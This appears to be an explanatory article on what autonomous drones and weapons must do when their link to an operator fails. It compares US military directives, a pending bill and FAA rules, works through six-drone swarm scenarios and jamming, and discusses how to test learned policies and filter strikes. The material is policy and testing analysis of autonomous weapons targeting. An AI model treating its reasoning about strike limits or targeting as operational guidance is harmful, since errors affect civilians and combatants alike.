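| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | HALO Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications degrade or fail | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms may not select new targets | No separate rule | Neither kind of weapon on an unmanned platform may select new targets |
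| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Time, area, set of targets and other constraints |
| Weapon cannot stay within the limits | End the attack or seek an operator's input | End the attack or obtain an operator's input | End the attack until an operator and a commander have evaluated it |
| Unintended behaviour | Testing includes analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour | The same, plus monitoring after fielding and tests of rapid reprogramming | Continuous monitoring for changes that call for new tests |

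The 2023 text is stricter than the 2012 version about when a weapon must end an attack. The 2012 wording referred to "seeking" an operator's input, which left some doubt about whether a jammed weapon could carry on if it sought input and got none. The 2023 wording requires the weapon to "obtain" input, which it cannot do over a dead link, so it has to stop once it can no longer keep to its limits. Losing the link does not itself oblige the weapon to stop, and it may go on without contact as long as it stays within the approved time, area and other constraints. How long and how widely it may operate therefore depends on those limits, for which the directive gives no numbers. Ten minutes over one square kilometre and three hours over 400 square kilometres could both be "consistent with commander and operator intentions".

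The HALO Act may also allow a weapon to keep searching for a whole class of targets to attack, such as every tank of one model, after the link fails. It forbids attacks on "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator has not selected beforehand, which could be read as allowing the operator to select an entire class. Under the 2023 directive, such a class does not count as a specific target group.

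The testing standard became more detailed but less absolute. Under the 2012 directive, testing, training and doctrine were to "ensure" that a weapon worked as anticipated against an adaptive opponent. Under the 2023 version, they were to provide "sufficient confidence" that it would. The newer wording is more realistic about what tests can do, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough.

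A Senate committee approved a broader framework in its draft defence bill in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to let an operator intervene or end an attack, include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and record how they selected targets. Manual control is of little use when a drone is jammed, because the operator needs the link to take over. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could supply the missing figures on combat drones. It would give the Pentagon's operational test office more to check, but the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds the same year.

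### The civilian rules

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a search robot or a drone carrying water. In the United States, the FAA's rules apply to the drone, and they are mostly about keeping a single aircraft predictable and away from others.

Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations covers most commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). It lets the pilot and the manufacturer decide whether a drone that loses its link returns, hovers or lands. Before take-off, the pilot must check that the control link works and make sure that the aircraft would pose no undue hazard to people, property or other aircraft if control were lost for any reason. In its glossary for pilots and air traffic controllers, the FAA also expects a drone with a lost link to carry out a predictable or planned manoeuvre. Controllers can clear the airspace around a drone only if they can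 work out where it will go.

Under Part 107, a person needs a waiver to fly more than one drone at a time or to fly one out of sight. Companies that fly hundreds of drones in light shows get such waivers, but their drones follow a script. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. A presidential order had asked for the final version by about February 2026. As proposed, Part 108 would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (599 kg), make the operating organisation responsible instead of an individual pilot, and let one person oversee several highly automated aircraft. The final text may differ. As late as October 2026, Aspen's fire department received permission for its drones through an individual waiver that requires someone to keep them in sight.

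A firefighting drone carrying 100 litres of liquid is far above the weight limit in Part 107, so its operator needs some other approval. The conditions of that approval determine what the drone must do if the link is lost.

At a wildfire, American agencies also follow standards from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, through which federal, state and other fire agencies set common procedures. The standards treat a drone as one more aircraft in crowded airspace. Its crew coordinates each flight with whoever supervises the aircraft over the fire, plans the lost-link manoeuvre in advance, and reports a lost link by radio so that helicopters and tankers can stay clear. The crew can still do this when the drone itself is out of contact. Because everyone expects the drone to follow the planned route, one that improvises its way home, however cleverly, could be more dangerous than one that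 keeps to the plan.

### Six drones without an operator

Suppose an operator is directing six drones: two unarmed scouts and four that carry a payload. A jammer or a ridge cuts all six off from the operator, but they can still communicate with each other. Each of the usual instructions for a lost link is clear when it applies to a single drone, but doesn't fully specify what a group of six should do.

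If all the drones return from 1 kilometre away at 10 metres per second, they reach home together after 100 seconds, and they arrive at the same point if they share one preset return height. Separating them by 15 metres in height would work for six drones, which would fit between 45 and 120 metres, just under the 400-foot (122-metre) ceiling in Part 107, but 25 drones would need a stack 360 metres tall. They could instead land one at a time, but with 20 seconds between landings the last of the 25 would wait eight minutes, perhaps on a battery that was already low. The drones are still in contact with each other and could agree on a landing order, but a lost-link instruction written for one aircraft doesn't include this step.

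Holding position avoids crowding at the home point, but the drones' batteries will run low at different times. The first drone to run low has to leave, and if it was relaying messages between the others, its departure splits the team. A return rule has the same effect when only one drone has lost its link to the operator. That drone turns back on schedule, and teammates whose messages passed through it lose contact too, so each drone's fail-safe can trigger the next one's. Landing scatters six aircraft over unchecked ground. In a war, the opponent can then pick one up, along with its payload and possibly its radio keys.

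Continuing with an approved task seems simplest when the drone assigned to it can still do it. If a person approved a strike by one drone and that drone crashes, another drone in the team could take over. The directive's definitions seem to allow this, because they concern who selected the target, not which aircraft strikes it. Over a wildfire, the same substitution sends a different aircraft along a path that the airspace supervisor never cleared.

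Team limits are also harder to keep than individual ones. Suppose the operator allows two strikes in total, and the jamming then splits the six drones into two groups, each with one scout and two armed drones. Neither group can tell whether the other has used a strike. If each assumes that both strikes are still available, the team could make four. Assigning the two strikes to two particular drones before take-off prevents this, but if one of those drones is lost, no other drone can make its strike.

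The last instruction is to select no new targets, but it can be unclear which targets count as new. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one. Driving at 5 metres per second for 20 minutes, the tanks could be anywhere within 6 kilometres of where they were spotted, an area of 113 square kilometres. A tank that the swarm finds there may never have belonged to the formation. According to the article, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm hit that tank.

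The directive regulates a "weapon system" but doesn't settle whether six cooperating drones are one system or six. If they are one, the system may not count as having lost communications while a single drone still has a working link. If they are six, a scout's role is hard to place, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, yet the scout may be the one that finds the target for an armed teammate. Just Security expects the definitions to come under more strain as weapons are networked together. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system. That would cover the scout, and it seems the better approach for a team, since the decision about a target can be spread over several machines.

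### An off switch for the opponent

The argument against requiring drones to abandon their mission when the link fails is that anyone with a strong enough jammer could then halt an attack without shooting anything down. Autonomous weapons would be useless in the very situation for which armies want them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that these weapons might be valuable because they could operate where communications are degraded or denied, and that US policy does not prohibit them.

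The June memorandum supports this side. It directs agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, and a duty to stop under jamming would let an adversary do that. But the same paragraph requires the systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, and neither is possible when the link is lost. The memorandum does not specify which aim comes first when they conflict, so the updated directive would have to.

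Critics such as Human Rights Watch object to machines that select and attack people without human judgment. Defenders answer that a person exercised that judgment earlier. The Congressional Research Service reads the directive as requiring a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The dispute is therefore largely over how quickly that approval goes out of date once the link is lost, which depends on the target's surroundings.

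Under the 2012 rule, a semi-autonomous drone that lost its link could still attack a target that a person had already selected, but it could not choose a new one. Both sides tend to overlook this compromise. Jamming the drone could not save a target already selected, but an opponent could still gain by jamming first and then scattering, as in the tank example. A commander who lost many missions that way would have good reason to complain.

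A tighter version of the 2023 approach could reduce that loss. The operator would set a time limit and an area for each target, based on how quickly the scene there might change, and the drone could continue within those limits with or without a link. Jamming would then do little to help the opponent before the time ran out, at which point the drone would have to stop. This still permits strikes that a person watching live video would have called off. Whether to accept them is a moral question as much as a technical one, but the officials who set the limits would at least be accountable for them.

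Those who write such limits for the American military may soon have only one command to address. The Pentagon wants to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, with initial operations by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The mission statement quoted in the article emphasises building drones quickly and cheaply.

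### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The UN's leadership wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security concluded in mid-2026 that the main goals had not been met, largely because states disagree about how to define such weapons. A group of government experts has been working on a draft text and was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Any text agreed there would still need ratification, so no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force late that year.

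Forty-two states supported one in a joint statement to the expert group in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website. The convention works by consensus, though, so a few objecting governments can block it.

The same article shows how much room for interpretation the existing standards leave. Britain asks for "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The American standard also relies on the word "appropriate", and an engineer can't determine from that word in any of the three what a drone should do in its first minute without a link. A treaty with similar wording would leave that question unanswered. A more useful clause would set out what a weapon may do after it loses contact and for how long. States could discuss such a clause without first agreeing on a definition of autonomy.

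### What a learned policy would have to show

The Pentagon's testing rules suit software with a known list of states. They require testers to characterise each new operating state and to retest when the possible transitions between states change. The handwritten state machines in DARPA's OFFSET experiments would fit these rules well, because an engineer can print the list of states and check what each one does when the link drops. A learned policy has no such list, so testers have to run it to get evidence of how it behaves.

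Six drones have 15 links among themselves and 6 to the operator. If each of the 21 links is either up or down, there are $2^{21}$ patterns of contact, about 2.1 million. Testing each for one simulated minute would take four years of simulated time. Computers can run these tests in parallel, but the tests would still leave out when each link fails, in what order, and what the drones are doing at that moment.

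Testers can instead sample. If the chance of a violation per mission is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent missions is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below 1 in 1,000, testers need

$$(1-0.001)^n\le0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge2{,}995$$

missions without a single violation. All of them must include a lost link, since a mission with a perfect link reveals little about this. Retraining the network can change its behaviour anywhere, so in principle the count starts again after every update. That sits badly with the directive's other demand, that developers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly.

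The calculation also assumes that the test missions resemble the real ones, but an opponent will look for situations the tests didn't cover. The directive calls for tests against adaptive adversaries. For a learned policy, this should mean having a team of testers or another trained network search for the timing and pattern of outages most likely to cause a violation. If the search finds no violations, that is much stronger evidence for the policy than a record of many ordinary missions.

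Enforcing the legal limits outside the neural network would remove much of the burden. The learned policy could propose actions, and a short handwritten safety filter would release a weapon only at a target on the operator's list, inside the approved area and before the approval expired. Reviewers could read the filter's code line by line. If the operator digitally signed each entry, a drone could also safely accept an approval that a teammate passed on.

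The filter still relies on learned perception. If the image software mistakes an unrelated vehicle for the approved one 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake across 50 such vehicles is about 40%, and the filter would allow a strike on any vehicle misidentified this way. A false satellite position could also put the drone outside the approved area while its software shows it inside. The evidence for a learned system would therefore have to include error rates for recognition and positioning under jamming, as well as a proof that no action can bypass the filter.

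Testers would need to check team-wide totals that no single drone can see, such as the number of strikes after the group has split. The directive also requires technologies that relevant personnel can audit and explain, so messages about targets and approvals would have to be readable by people, unlike HetNet's learned codes.

Civilian teams have an easier task because their rules mainly require predictable behavior. A wildfire drone could search using a learned policy while in contact with its operator, then switch to a fixed, published route when it loses contact. Testers would have to show that the switch always happens, that six drones can switch at once without colliding, and that each has enough battery left to finish its route.
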